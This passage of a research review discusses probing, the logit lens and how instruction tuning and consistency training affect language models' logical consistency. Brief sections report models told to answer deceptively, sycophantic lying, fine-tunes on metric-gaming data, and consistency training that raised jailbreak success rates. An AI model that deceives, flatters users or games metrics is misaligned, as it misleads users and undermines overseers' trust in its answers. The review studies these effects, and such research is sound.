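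Lee reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so a probe that always chose the larger group would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.50 on the model's input vectors and 0.69 at layer 12, peaked at 0.79 at layer 18, and scored 0.76 at the last layer. There were only 17 coherent texts, so misclassifying one more of them would lower balanced accuracy by about 0.03. A single text could therefore account for the whole decline from layer 18 to the last layer.

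The controls are better than in many small studies. Lee kept all five versions of a case together when splitting the data, so the probe could not train on one wording and be tested on another. Classifiers that used only the text's length, its words or its character sequences scored between 0.49 and 0.54. Lee also shuffled the labels within each case 1,999 times and got a p-value of 0.018 for the peak after correcting for the number of layers.

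The probe may still partly detect something other than coherence that the coherent texts share, because they were all written as controls. The study also covers only one model, and the coherence of one statement is different from consistency between several answers.

Gemma's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. It called 58 of the 85 texts paradoxes and recognised only 7 of the 17 coherent ones. Its balanced accuracy at telling coherent texts from incoherent ones was 0.67, compared with 0.76 for the probe at the last layer. That gap amounts to about three coherent texts. We would expect a gap in this direction if the model kept information that its answers did not express, but this one is too small to establish that.

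### When readable information doesn't decide the answer

A probe's score at the last layer is informative about the model's reasoning only if the model uses what the probe detects. A probe can detect information that the model does not use, as experiments on very small models show. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recently opened one. A probe's estimates of how deeply the brackets were nested had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth on the harder sequences, but removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

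If the probe for depth had failed at the last layer of these models, that would not have been a reason to doubt their handling of brackets. But when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that the same kind of information helped to select the right bracket. A finding that a model does not use some information may hold only for the place where the researcher removed it.

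*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a less extreme split in Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The researchers told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a truth probe from earlier research. They broke the model's state down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then ranked the features by how much they counted in the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's own answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features.

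Removing features that were on both lists flipped 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on how many features were removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference was smaller on statements that had not been used in the ranking, at 12.2% against 8.5%. In one test, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve. The shared features influence the answer, but removing them did not uncover a hidden truthful answer.

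*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on questions closer to logic. The 80 yes/no questions stated evidence that contradicts common sense, for instance by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained only on questions where the evidence agrees with common sense recovered the answer that the evidence supports in at least 96.9% of cases. The models themselves gave that answer in 35–52.5% of cases.

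The logit lens also scored only 50–58% on intermediate states from which the probe could recover the answer. The probe still scored over 91% at two layers that Ding and Zhang had fixed in advance, so the result does not depend on picking the best layer. It also beat a control probe trained on shuffled labels by 30 to 36 points.

Ding and Zhang conclude that the spoken answer reverts to common sense, but the scores fit that badly. The common-sense answer is always wrong on these questions, so a model that consistently gave it would score close to 0%, not 50%. A bias towards one word looks at least as likely. Always answering "no" would score 52.5%, the top of the models' range, and always answering "yes" would score 47.5%, the accuracy of both Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B. Ding and Zhang reject a bias because the correct answers are almost evenly split, but that split is why a model that always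 gave the same answer would score near 50%. With such a bias, the information would still be present and unexpressed. However, the probe has a fitted threshold between "yes" and "no" and the model's output has none, so a fairer comparison might remove part of the gap between them.

They also intervened in Qwen2.5 7B. For 30 pairs of common-sense questions that reverse cause and effect, removing the probe-like direction at layer 27 shrank the difference between the model's predictions by 96%. The direction therefore affects how the model distinguishes the two questions, but changing only the amount of it in the state did not reliably change yes/no answers. Replacing the entire state with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers. However, the model has 28 layers, so little computation remained after layer 27, and the replacement may simply have imported the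 other question's answer. If so, the corrections are not evidence that the original state contained a hidden correct answer.

### Validity and plausibility

Late layers can also hold logical information that does control the answer. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) studied ten instruct models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types, half with conclusions that are true in the real world and half with false ones. A false conclusion such as "Some dogs are cats" can still follow logically from the premises if at least one of them is false.

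The models often confused validity with plausibility. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5 32B judged 100% of valid arguments correctly when the conclusion was plausible but only 61% when it was not. For invalid arguments, accuracy was 98% with implausible conclusions and 68% with plausible ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues average the two gaps to get a "content effect" of 0.348, where 1 would mean that the model judged every argument by plausibility alone. Letting the model reason in writing reduced the effect to 0.096.

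To find where the model represents validity, they took the average state before it judged an argument valid and subtracted the average state before it judged one invalid:

v(validity) = mean state for "valid" − mean state for "invalid"

Bertolazzi and colleagues did the same for judgements of whether single statements are true, which gave a direction for plausibility. Adding or subtracting either direction at a late layer flipped nearly all the corresponding judgements, but doing so at early layers flipped almost none. The two directions were similar, with an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.64, whereas the cosines between validity and two unrelated concepts were at most 0.17 in absolute value. Adding the plausibility direction could change judgements of validity, and vice versa. They reduced the content effect and improved accuracy by using a direction designed to separate validity from plausibility.

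The directions come from the model's own judgements, including the wrong ones, and close to the output they may partly represent the word the model is about to produce. A lower score at the last layer therefore doesn't show that the model had correctly identified the valid arguments in earlier layers. The effect of plausibility on validity is more informative, because the two tasks use different answer words. It suggests that some errors arise because the model mixes validity with plausibility. The validity score in late layers could then fall for implausible arguments and rise for plausible ones without any general loss of logic.

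Accuracy alone may not reveal such a mixture. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why with an example. Let T be 1 for a valid argument and 0 for an invalid one, and let N be 1 for a plausible argument and 0 for an implausible one. A probe that outputs T and a probe that outputs T + 0.9N both rank every valid argument above every invalid one, but the second also responds strongly to a change in plausibility alone.

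Klein found this in practice with restaurant reviews. Several probes for the reviewer's opinion of the service, trained on data in which opinions of food and service usually agreed, were about equally accurate. But when only the opinion of the food changed, their scores moved by 54–83% of the gap between good and bad service. A validity probe trained mostly on arguments with plausible, valid conclusions could have the same fault, which could be worse at some layers than at others.

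### What a claim of late loss needs

A convincing study would compare, at every layer, the trained model with an untrained one of the same architecture. If the trained model's score falls from 80% to 70% while the untrained model's falls from 65% to 55%, the decline probably comes from the architecture or the probe.

It would also include a control task. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe can do well by memorising words, so researchers assign random labels to words and check how well the same probe learns them. For logical relations, it would be useful to add two sets of minimal pairs, one that changes only plausibility and one that changes only validity. The output of a validity probe should change only for the second set.

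Each layer needs its own readout, with its own threshold, fitted on separate data. The logit lens is still a useful additional check because its fixed readout cannot learn the labels, as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes.

The strongest evidence that late layers overturn a right answer would be an intervention that restores it. A researcher could select questions on which a middle layer favours the right answer but the output is wrong, then disable the late components suspected of causing the change. A version of this test, in which late attention is removed, has already succeeded for some prompts with misleading cues. Disabling random components of the same size should not restore the answer, and questions that the model already answered correctly should stay correct.

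A failed intervention proves much less. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that the direction a probe uses to read correctness may not be the best one for changing the model's behaviour. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 25 prompts where the model suppressed a true answer. Removing the probe's direction restored none of the true answers, while removing the direction of the false answer restored 11. *Refit the Probe* (2026) adds that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information, because other directions may carry it too. Researchers should therefore fit a new probe after the removal to see whether any of the information is left.

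A successful intervention can be misleading if it only pushes the model towards "yes", since that would correct every wrong "no". Researchers should therefore run the same intervention on the negated questions, where the correct answers are reversed. If the late layers had overturned a coherent set of answers, undoing that change should make the answers to both versions correct.

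## Does instruction tuning make models more consistent?

Instruction data often contain the same request in many wordings, with similar responses, so training on them could teach a model to respond similarly when a request is reworded. Fierro and colleagues tested this in 2024 and knew of no earlier study that had. They found that tuned models were more consistent on almost every measure they reported, but most of those measures concern rewording, and their results on logical relations are weaker.

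### One base model and ten tuned versions

The study compared LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, with ten versions that another group had tuned, each on a different dataset. The datasets ranged from 15,000 instructions written by one company's employees to 210,000 examples in which ChatGPT wrote both sides of a conversation. All ten versions had the same starting model and training format, so differences between them should come mainly from the data.

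| Measure | LLaMA-7B | Ten tuned versions | Versions better than LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in MMLU accuracy (points, lower is better) | 1.6 | 0.2–1.1 | 10 |
| Same answer to ParaRel paraphrases (%) | 81.9 | 80.5–84.8 | 8 |
| BECEL, paraphrase (%) | 84.7 | 84.8–89.4 | 10 |
| BECEL, negation (%) | 42.3 | 42.8–51.9 | 10 |
| BECEL, symmetry (%) | 80.7 | 77.0–81.6 | 3 |

The spread is the gap between the best and worst accuracy across three wordings of the exam's instructions. It can miss inconsistency, because a model may have the same accuracy under two wordings but get different questions right.

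On ParaRel, six versions improved and four did not change meaningfully. Fierro and colleagues treat only differences larger than 1.4 points as meaningful, which is the standard deviation of LLaMA's score across three prompts.

Before the BECEL tests, every model, including LLaMA, was fine-tuned on each of four classification tasks. The scores therefore show whether instruction tuning gives a better starting point for further training, but not how often instruction-tuned models contradict themselves when asked questions without that training.

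### Rewording is easier than logic

The last row of the table averages the study's results for individual tasks, which appear only in its appendix. Symmetry, one of the few logical properties in the study, means that a model gives the appropriate label when two sentences swap places. It got slightly worse in seven of the ten versions.

Negation scores also differ greatly between tasks, which the average doesn't show. BECEL negates part of an input so that the correct label changes, and a model passes if its prediction changes too.

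| Task | LLaMA-7B (%) | Ten tuned versions (%) | Versions better than LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 83.4 | 77.0–86.3 | 3 |
| RTE: the same question, different texts | 47.1 | 54.3–62.8 | 10 |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 32.1 | 23.5–50.0 | 9 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in both sentences? | 6.9 | 6.7–11.9 | 9 |

Instruction tuning helped on RTE in every case but hurt on SNLI in six of ten, although both test the same skill. On WiC, all the models kept their original answer at least 88% of the time, while random guessing between two labels would keep it half the time. On average, instruction tuning made these models somewhat more sensitive to negation, but they started from a very low level and did not improve on every task.

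Accuracy also improved, from 31.1% to between 33.6% and 45.3% on MMLU and from 74.4% to between 74.8% and 78.4% on BECEL. Higher accuracy would explain some of the gain in consistency, but not all of it. On RTE, the version trained on ChatGPT's conversations with itself was 2.9 points less accurate than LLaMA but 11.1 points more consistent under negation.

Training on similar tasks may explain another part. The two versions with the highest negation scores were trained on Flan V2, a collection of labelled datasets rewritten as instructions. Some of those datasets may closely resemble the BECEL tasks.

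Two other model families gave different results. Flan-T5 XL, a tuned version of T5, had a smaller MMLU spread than its base model (0.3 against 2.1 points) and gave the same answer to ParaRel paraphrases more often (80.1% against 75.5%). In Falcon-7B, tuning left the spread at 3.8 points and lowered the ParaRel score from 76.2% to 72.2%. Fierro and colleagues suggest that their prompts may not have suited Falcon. They report averages for negation above 99% in both families, before and after tuning, but their task-by-task results imply averages that rise from 28% to 66% in T5 and from 35% to 40% in Falcon.

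### The prompts were different too

On ParaRel, LLaMA continued plain text, sometimes after an opening such as "Everyone knows that", while the tuned versions received a chat layout and an instruction such as "Complete the sentence with as few words as possible." Such an instruction narrows the range of likely next words, so the tuned versions may give two paraphrases the same top answer more often even if tuning has changed nothing else.

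Fierro and colleagues used different prompts because each kind of model expects a different kind of input. Ignoring this difference can cause real problems. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given prompts in the chat layout. The base model in that study therefore also had to be given plain text, and the paper acknowledges that its comparison mixes the effects of training and layout as a result. The paper suggests that a better control would be to show the base model a few worked examples in a format that matches the instructions.

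### Does tuning help a model recall facts?

To explain the ParaRel gains, Fierro and colleagues used an existing account of how a transformer recalls a fact. In this account, a model given the prompt "Seinfeld originally aired on" first adds related information, such as "comedy" and "NBC", to the state at "Seinfeld". Next, information about the relation (here, being broadcast by a network) moves to the last position. Finally, attention extracts the matching item, "NBC", and brings it to the last position, where the model answers.

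They measured the first step by applying the logit lens to the subject's last token and calculating the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that also appear in Wikipedia passages mentioning the subject. This share was lower in LLaMA than in every tuned version. For the second step, they compared the states of paraphrases and unrelated queries in layers 3 to 8, where the relation seemed to have the most influence, and found no clear improvement from tuning.

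The third step uses a different measure, the number of extraction events. An extraction event occurs when an attention block's update, read with the lens, has the model's final answer as its top token. Among the ten tuned versions, those with more extraction events were also more consistent, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.93 in seven layers between layers 13 and 21. Fierro and colleagues conclude that tuning improves recall of facts about the subject, and that this makes a model more consistent as long as tuning does not damage extraction.

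This account is plausible but hard to test with eleven models, because the researchers use each factor, recall and extraction, to explain exceptions to the other. The version trained on OpenAssistant data recalls more about the subject than LLaMA but is no more consistent, which the researchers attribute to poorer extraction. LLaMA has one of the highest extraction rates but is less consistent than most tuned versions, and they attribute this to poorer recall.

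The evidence also depends on the logit lens, which can be inaccurate in middle layers, and on prompts that differed between the base and tuned models. A causal test would be to copy the hidden state at "Seinfeld" from a tuned version into LLaMA and check whether LLaMA then answers paraphrases more consistently.

The conclusion places extraction in the last layers, but the strongest evidence comes from the middle of LLaMA's 32 layers, so it only weakly supports the idea that tuning stabilises the last layers. The evidence also concerns factual recall, which does not guarantee logical consistency. A model could recall that Seinfeld aired on NBC and still answer "NBC" when asked which network did not show it.

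### Newer base and instruct models

Comparisons with newer models have mostly had similar results. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) compares twelve instruct models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, to their base versions. It tests whether a model that treats a statement as true still does so when another statement comes before it.

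A probe classifies each statement's internal state as true, false or neither. Statements that it classifies as true count as the model's beliefs. For a belief P, the researchers pair it with every other statement x that the probe did not classify as false, and a second probe reads the state for "Given x, P". The stability of P is

γ(P) = share of statements x for which the probability of "Given x, P" being true is above t

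The threshold t is the lowest probability of truth among the model's beliefs. If a model has 1,000 suitable statements x, and P stays above the threshold with 880 of them, γ is 0.88. γ typically averaged 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.71 for what medicines treat, and 0.74 for what words mean.

Instruction-tuned models were more stable in most of the matched comparisons, but the size of the difference varied between models and subjects, and sometimes the tuned model was less stable. This evidence is broader than results from a single LLaMA model.

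It is still closer to evidence of invariance than of logical consistency. In most pairs, x has nothing to do with P. "Surat is in India", for example, has no bearing on whether Paris is in France, so γ mainly tests whether an irrelevant premise affects the model's judgement. As Dies and colleagues recognise, a false belief that nothing could change would also have a γ of 1.

They also tested whether the instruct models' probabilities were logically coherent. In the three-valued logic they use, for example, "Given x, P" cannot be more likely to be false than P. At most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four such rules exactly, but the typical correction needed was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. The instruct models are therefore close to coherent on this measure, though some of the error may come from the probes used to obtain the probabilities.

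The measure is modestly related to behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities on their own, then had a simulated user challenge the model three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of these.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the directions that represent truth in the residual streams of the base, instruction-tuned and fully trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and found them very similar. Probes trained on the base model also worked about as well on the later versions as probes trained on those versions. This suggests that tuning mostly keeps a representation of truth that the base model already had.

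*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found an exception in sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear), whose representation moved further from those of other kinds of lying after post-training. A truth probe could therefore miss sycophantic lies more often in a tuned model than in its base version.

Different prompts can also distort this comparison. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on the same statements with and without an instruction to judge their correctness. For factual questions, the two sets of probes pointed in almost unrelated directions in the early and middle layers. If only the tuned model receives an instruction, a difference between its truth direction and the base model's may come from the prompt.

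*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same multiple-choice questions. The prompts stated a wrong answer as plain fact, without "I believe", because that phrase presupposes a conversation that a base model has not learned to follow. The prompts for the two versions differed only in their chat layout. Post-training left the components that retrieve the answer almost unchanged and strengthened those that carry the wrong answer stated in the prompt. A tuned model could therefore retrieve correct answers as well as its base version and still be more likely to abandon them when the prompt states a wrong one.

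There is less evidence on logic itself. Earlier studies summarised in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that larger models could be less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that only instruction tuning reduced this problem. One of these studies, using a benchmark it built of about 400,000 sentences, found that fine-tuning improved how models handle negation but did not fully fix it.

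Tuning can also change which logical rules a model applies. Traditional logic allows the step from "All unicorns have horns" to "Some unicorns have horns" because it assumes that unicorns exist. Modern logic doesn't assume this, so it rejects the step. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) compared base, instruct and "thinking" versions, which write out long reasoning, and found that post-training could shift a model towards the modern rule. In one case, though, the instruct version followed the modern rule and the thinking version drifted back towards the traditional one. A model that mixes the two rules contradicts itself, even if each answer is defensible under one of them.

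### Fine-tuning can make a model contradict itself

Instruction tuning is one kind of supervised fine-tuning, and other kinds can reduce consistency sharply. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose clear questions with high stakes or an obvious right answer, so that a coherent model would have little reason to change its answer. One question was whether it is fine to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back.

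A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. The measure of incoherence is the entropy of these groups:

H = −Σ p(k) × ln p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of answers in group k. H is 0 if all 20 answers agree, 0.20 if they split 19 to 1, and 0.69 if they split 10 to 10. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of positions, which is 2 for the even split.

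Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average H of 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question, and took a single position on 71–94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues then tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had been trained on narrow and mostly undesirable material, such as insecure code, answers that game a metric, or economics with a political slant. Their average H was 0.10 to 0.85 higher than that of the original GPT-4.1. The version trained on insecure code reached 0.89, or 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original always gave the same one.

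A general loss of ability may explain some of this inconsistency. The two most incoherent models scored 74% and 78% on school mathematics problems, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1. But most of the other fine-tunes lost no accuracy on these problems and still contradicted themselves more than GPT-4.1.

Graham and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding written reasoning to the training answers lowered H by 0.16 to 0.33 in three models, but it remained well above the level of ordinary models. Rewriting the economics answers in the tone of an assistant made no clear difference on the main questions, although models trained on the rewritten answers were as stable as ordinary models in a smaller test of 20 factual questions. Mixing the economics data with an equal number of harmless examples restored consistency to its original level. Breadth of data may therefore matter, but the researchers ran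 few trials and did not test mixing on the insecure-code or metric-gaming data.

The judge grouped answers reliably. When the same answers were put in a different order, its verdict on whether they contained more than one position stayed the same 92% of the time, and it correctly sorted all 87 artificial sets with known groups. The choice of questions is more debatable because, as Graham and colleagues point out, their idea of a clear-cut answer tends to match what developers train models to say, which could favour ordinary chat models.

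The study does not compare a base model with its instruct version, because GPT-4.1 was already instruction-tuned. It also measures contradictions only between repeated answers to the same question, so a model that always affirmed both a claim and its opposite would get the best possible score, zero, on each question. The results do show that supervised fine-tuning does not by itself make a model's answers more stable, and that a model can lose consistency it gained from earlier training.

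### Training for consistency directly

Developers can also make consistency the goal of training. In consistency training, a model sees a clean prompt and a "wrapped" version with something added, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B. Training then makes its response to the wrapped prompt more like its response to the clean one. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared four methods that differ in what has to match:

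- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give its clean answer to the wrapped prompt.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the residual stream.
- MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches states inside the feed-forward blocks.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how much each attention head attends to each position.

They applied the methods to five models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, all of them already tuned. The two main targets were sycophancy and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. For sycophancy, they measured how far a hint raises the chance that the model picks a suggested wrong answer:

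effect of hint = P(suggested answer | hint) − P(suggested answer | no hint)

If a hint raises the chance from 10% to 50%, its effect is 40 points. If training reduces the 50% to 14%, the effect falls to 4 points, which is 10% of the original effect. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Method | Effect of hint remaining, held-out prompts | Effect of hint remaining, MMLU | Sycophantic answers, separate benchmark | Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm |
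|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 78% | 36% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | 80% | – |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 84% | 37% |
| AttCT | 2% | 9% | 84% | 27% |

Matching internal states almost removed the effect of hints like those in training. It helped much less on a separate sycophancy benchmark, where a score of 50% would mean no sycophancy. The models may have learned to ignore one kind of hint without becoming much less sycophantic in general. Gautam and colleagues found no sign that the training reduced MMLU accuracy by much.

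Only AttCT lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks. It reduced successful attacks on ClearHarm in four models but raised them from 6% to 27% in Qwen3-4B, which had previously refused almost everything. The entry for ACT is blank because the study's tables conflict. According to a note in one, the researchers did not test ACT on jailbreaks, but another lists the same figures for ACT as for BCT.

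This kind of consistency training rewards invariance. It uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt as the standard, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to both prompts incurs no loss. None of the four methods has a loss term that compares a question with its negation.

Consistency training can also teach a model bad habits. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm after repeated rejections, the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied consistency training to models that had deliberately been given bad behaviour, and found that it affected that behaviour in every case.

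The best layers to match depend on whether training matches feed-forward states or attention. For Gemma 3 4B, hints had an effect of about 53 points before training. Matching feed-forward states in every layer reduced this to 7.0 points, compared with 9.2 for the last half of the layers and 10.8 for the last quarter. Matching attention in every layer reduced it to 0.5 points, and matching attention only in the last quarter reduced it to less than 0.1. On held-out prompts, however, the two attention variants were almost level (2.3 and 2.1 points), and these results seem to come from single runs.

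A penalty on late attention heads can change how earlier layers work, because what those heads attend to depends on the states they receive. The second result therefore does not mean that the fault was in the late layers. Interventions on Gemma 3 4B point to the middle of the network. For all four methods, blocking the change that training had made to the residual stream at any one of several middle layers removed nearly all of the training's effect. Gautam and colleagues also copied a single middle-layer state from a model trained to match internal states into the original model. On questions where only the trained model had resisted the hint, this recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy.

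BCT changed the residual stream in a different direction from the other three methods. Each of those three also reduced the internal mismatches that the other two target. BCT mainly made the outputs match more closely and did much less to bring internal states closer together.

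## Does instruction tuning hide inconsistency, or create it?

Instruction tuning can make a model's answers more consistent without fixing the step that caused the inconsistency. Suppose a base model answers "yes" to both "Is this coin silver?" and "Is it not silver?", while its tuned version answers both correctly. Tuning may have repaired the faulty step, or later layers may now correct its result. Tuning can also introduce inconsistencies that the base model didn't have.

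| | Base model's answers | Tuned model's answers | Internal measure of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | inconsistent | consistent | improves |
| Hiding | inconsistent | consistent | stays bad or gets worse |
| Amplifying | somewhat inconsistent | more inconsistent | varies |
| Creating | consistent | inconsistent | varies |

To tell whether instruction tuning hides inconsistency or creates it, a researcher has to ask the base and tuned models the same questions in similar prompts. To show that tuning hides inconsistency, the researcher also has to measure something inside the model that affects its output.

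### The claim that tuning changes only style

The 2023 LIMA study fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 examples and produced a capable assistant. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, tuning would leave the base model's contradictions in place, hidden by a more polished style, and would rarely create new ones.

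*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) directly compares tuned models with their base models, token by token. For each of 1,000 instructions, a tuned model wrote a response, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, the researchers gave the base model the instruction and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The researchers call the remaining tokens "shifted" and put their share at 5–7% in three pairs of models, although the averages above imply nearly 8%.

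Most shifted tokens were words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or parts of apologies and disclaimers. Tokens that carried facts mostly did not shift. Lin and colleagues also gave base models a system prompt and three worked examples in an assistant's style. With these, the base models could match or beat tuned versions on ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and factuality.

These percentages are a poor measure of logical consistency, because a contradiction can depend on one token. If a tuned model opens a 200-token response with "No" where the base model would have written "Yes", 99.5% of the positions could still be unshifted. The reversal might not count as a shift either, since a base model that ranks "Yes" first may well rank "No" second. The base model is also given the tuned model's earlier words, so after "No, because" it only has to continue an answer that it might never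 have started. Lin and colleagues found the largest shifts at the start of responses, where a yes/no answer usually appears.

The hypothesis is also hard to test because it does not precisely define terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out. Some critics take it to predict that performance should stop improving after very little tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which improvements in style levelled off after about 100 examples, as predicted, but reasoning kept improving with more data.

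Tuning can change how a model interprets a logical word, and therefore which of its answers contradict each other. "Some" can mean "at least one, possibly all" (the literal reading) or "some but not all" (the pragmatic reading). A model that affirms "All dogs are mammals" and denies "Some dogs are mammals" contradicts itself on the literal reading but not on the pragmatic one. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) measured which reading models favour when they answer without written reasoning. The base version of OLMo-3 read "some" pragmatically in 75.6% of items, but in only 39.7% after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. After reinforcement learning on mathematics from the same base, the figure was 78.2%. In Tülu-3, preference training lowered it from 46.2% to 14.1%.

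*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether tuning changes what a model represents or how the model uses it to answer. In one part of the study, six base models and their tuned versions, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, were asked whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, including the base models. Several base models still answered poorly, and tuning repaired their answers. Tuning therefore reduced the inconsistency instead of hiding it, by bringing the output into line with correct information already inside the model.

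Laubrock then swapped internal states between the base and tuned versions of four models, at selected positions in the prompt. From the middle layers onwards, the repair came from the states after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. In lower layers, the states at the statement also contributed, strongly in one model. Tuning therefore mostly changed how the models used existing information to answer. However, two of the four base models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on "True" and "False", so part of the repair may be learning to answer the question at all.

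### A wrong preference in the middle layers

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, reports a pattern closer to hiding inconsistency than creating it. The models got nearly all the questions right, but their middle layers often favoured the wrong answer (a "wrong-dip") before later layers corrected it (a "late rescue"). This is the opposite of late-layer collapse, in which the middle layers have the better answer.

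The study compares base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. (Deng counts 17 models, although the nine pairs in the results make 18.) The questions form 278 minimal pairs. Of these, 200 swap a value, 48 add an explicit negation and 30 concern permission. The two contexts in a pair differ only in the element that reverses the right answer, and share the same two candidate answers. At each layer ℓ, Deng uses the logit lens to calculate

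margin(ℓ) = score of one candidate answer − score of the other

DiD(ℓ) = margin(ℓ) in context a − margin(ℓ) in context b

DiD stands for "difference in differences". Here is an invented example with the candidate answers "yes" and "no".

| Score for "yes" minus score for "no" | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| a: "Entry is permitted. May I enter?" | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| b: "Entry is not permitted. May I enter?" | +1.4 | −2.0 |
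| DiD | −0.4 | +5.0 |

The subtraction cancels any preference for "yes" that both contexts share. The wrong-dip is the largest movement against the sign of the final DiD, between 25% and 90% of the way through the layers. In this example it is 0.4.

A negative DiD means only that the change in context moved the scores in the wrong direction, so it does not establish Deng's claim that the middle layers commit to the wrong answer. In the example, the middle layer gives "yes" the higher score in both contexts, so its answer to question a is correct.

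The scoring behind the reported accuracy, which was at least 97% for every model, may also be lenient. Deng treats the final DiD as the model's decision, but its sign can be correct even if one of the two answers is wrong. The base models in Zhou and colleagues' study nearly always passed the same kind of comparison, yet got about half of the negated prompts wrong. When Deng let two models (7B and 8B) answer 96 more natural pairs in their own words, accuracy fell to 69% and 54%. Good results on the minimal pairs therefore don't mean that these models' answers are consistent in general.

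#### Is the dip real?

A tuned lens trained on the test material shrank the dip, while one trained on general text restored it. This fits the earlier warning that a tuned lens can absorb whatever the late layers regularly do. To avoid relying on a lens, Deng transplanted middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there. These states pushed the output towards the wrong answer. The check mattered most for Llama 3, where the logit lens showed a dip of 0.72 and the transplant showed one of only 0.023.

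After the transplant, later layers in the neutral prompt can no longer attend to the original question, so the test shows only what the state leads to by itself. At a dip, the state may already contain the right information that the model has not yet turned into a preference for the right word. Laubrock's probes recovered the truth of negated statements two-thirds of the way through base models whose answers were poor.

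#### What instruction tuning does to the dip

The table shows how much larger the dip is in the instruct version than in the base version, as measured by transplant. A t value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

| Model | Instruct minus base | t |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
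| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |

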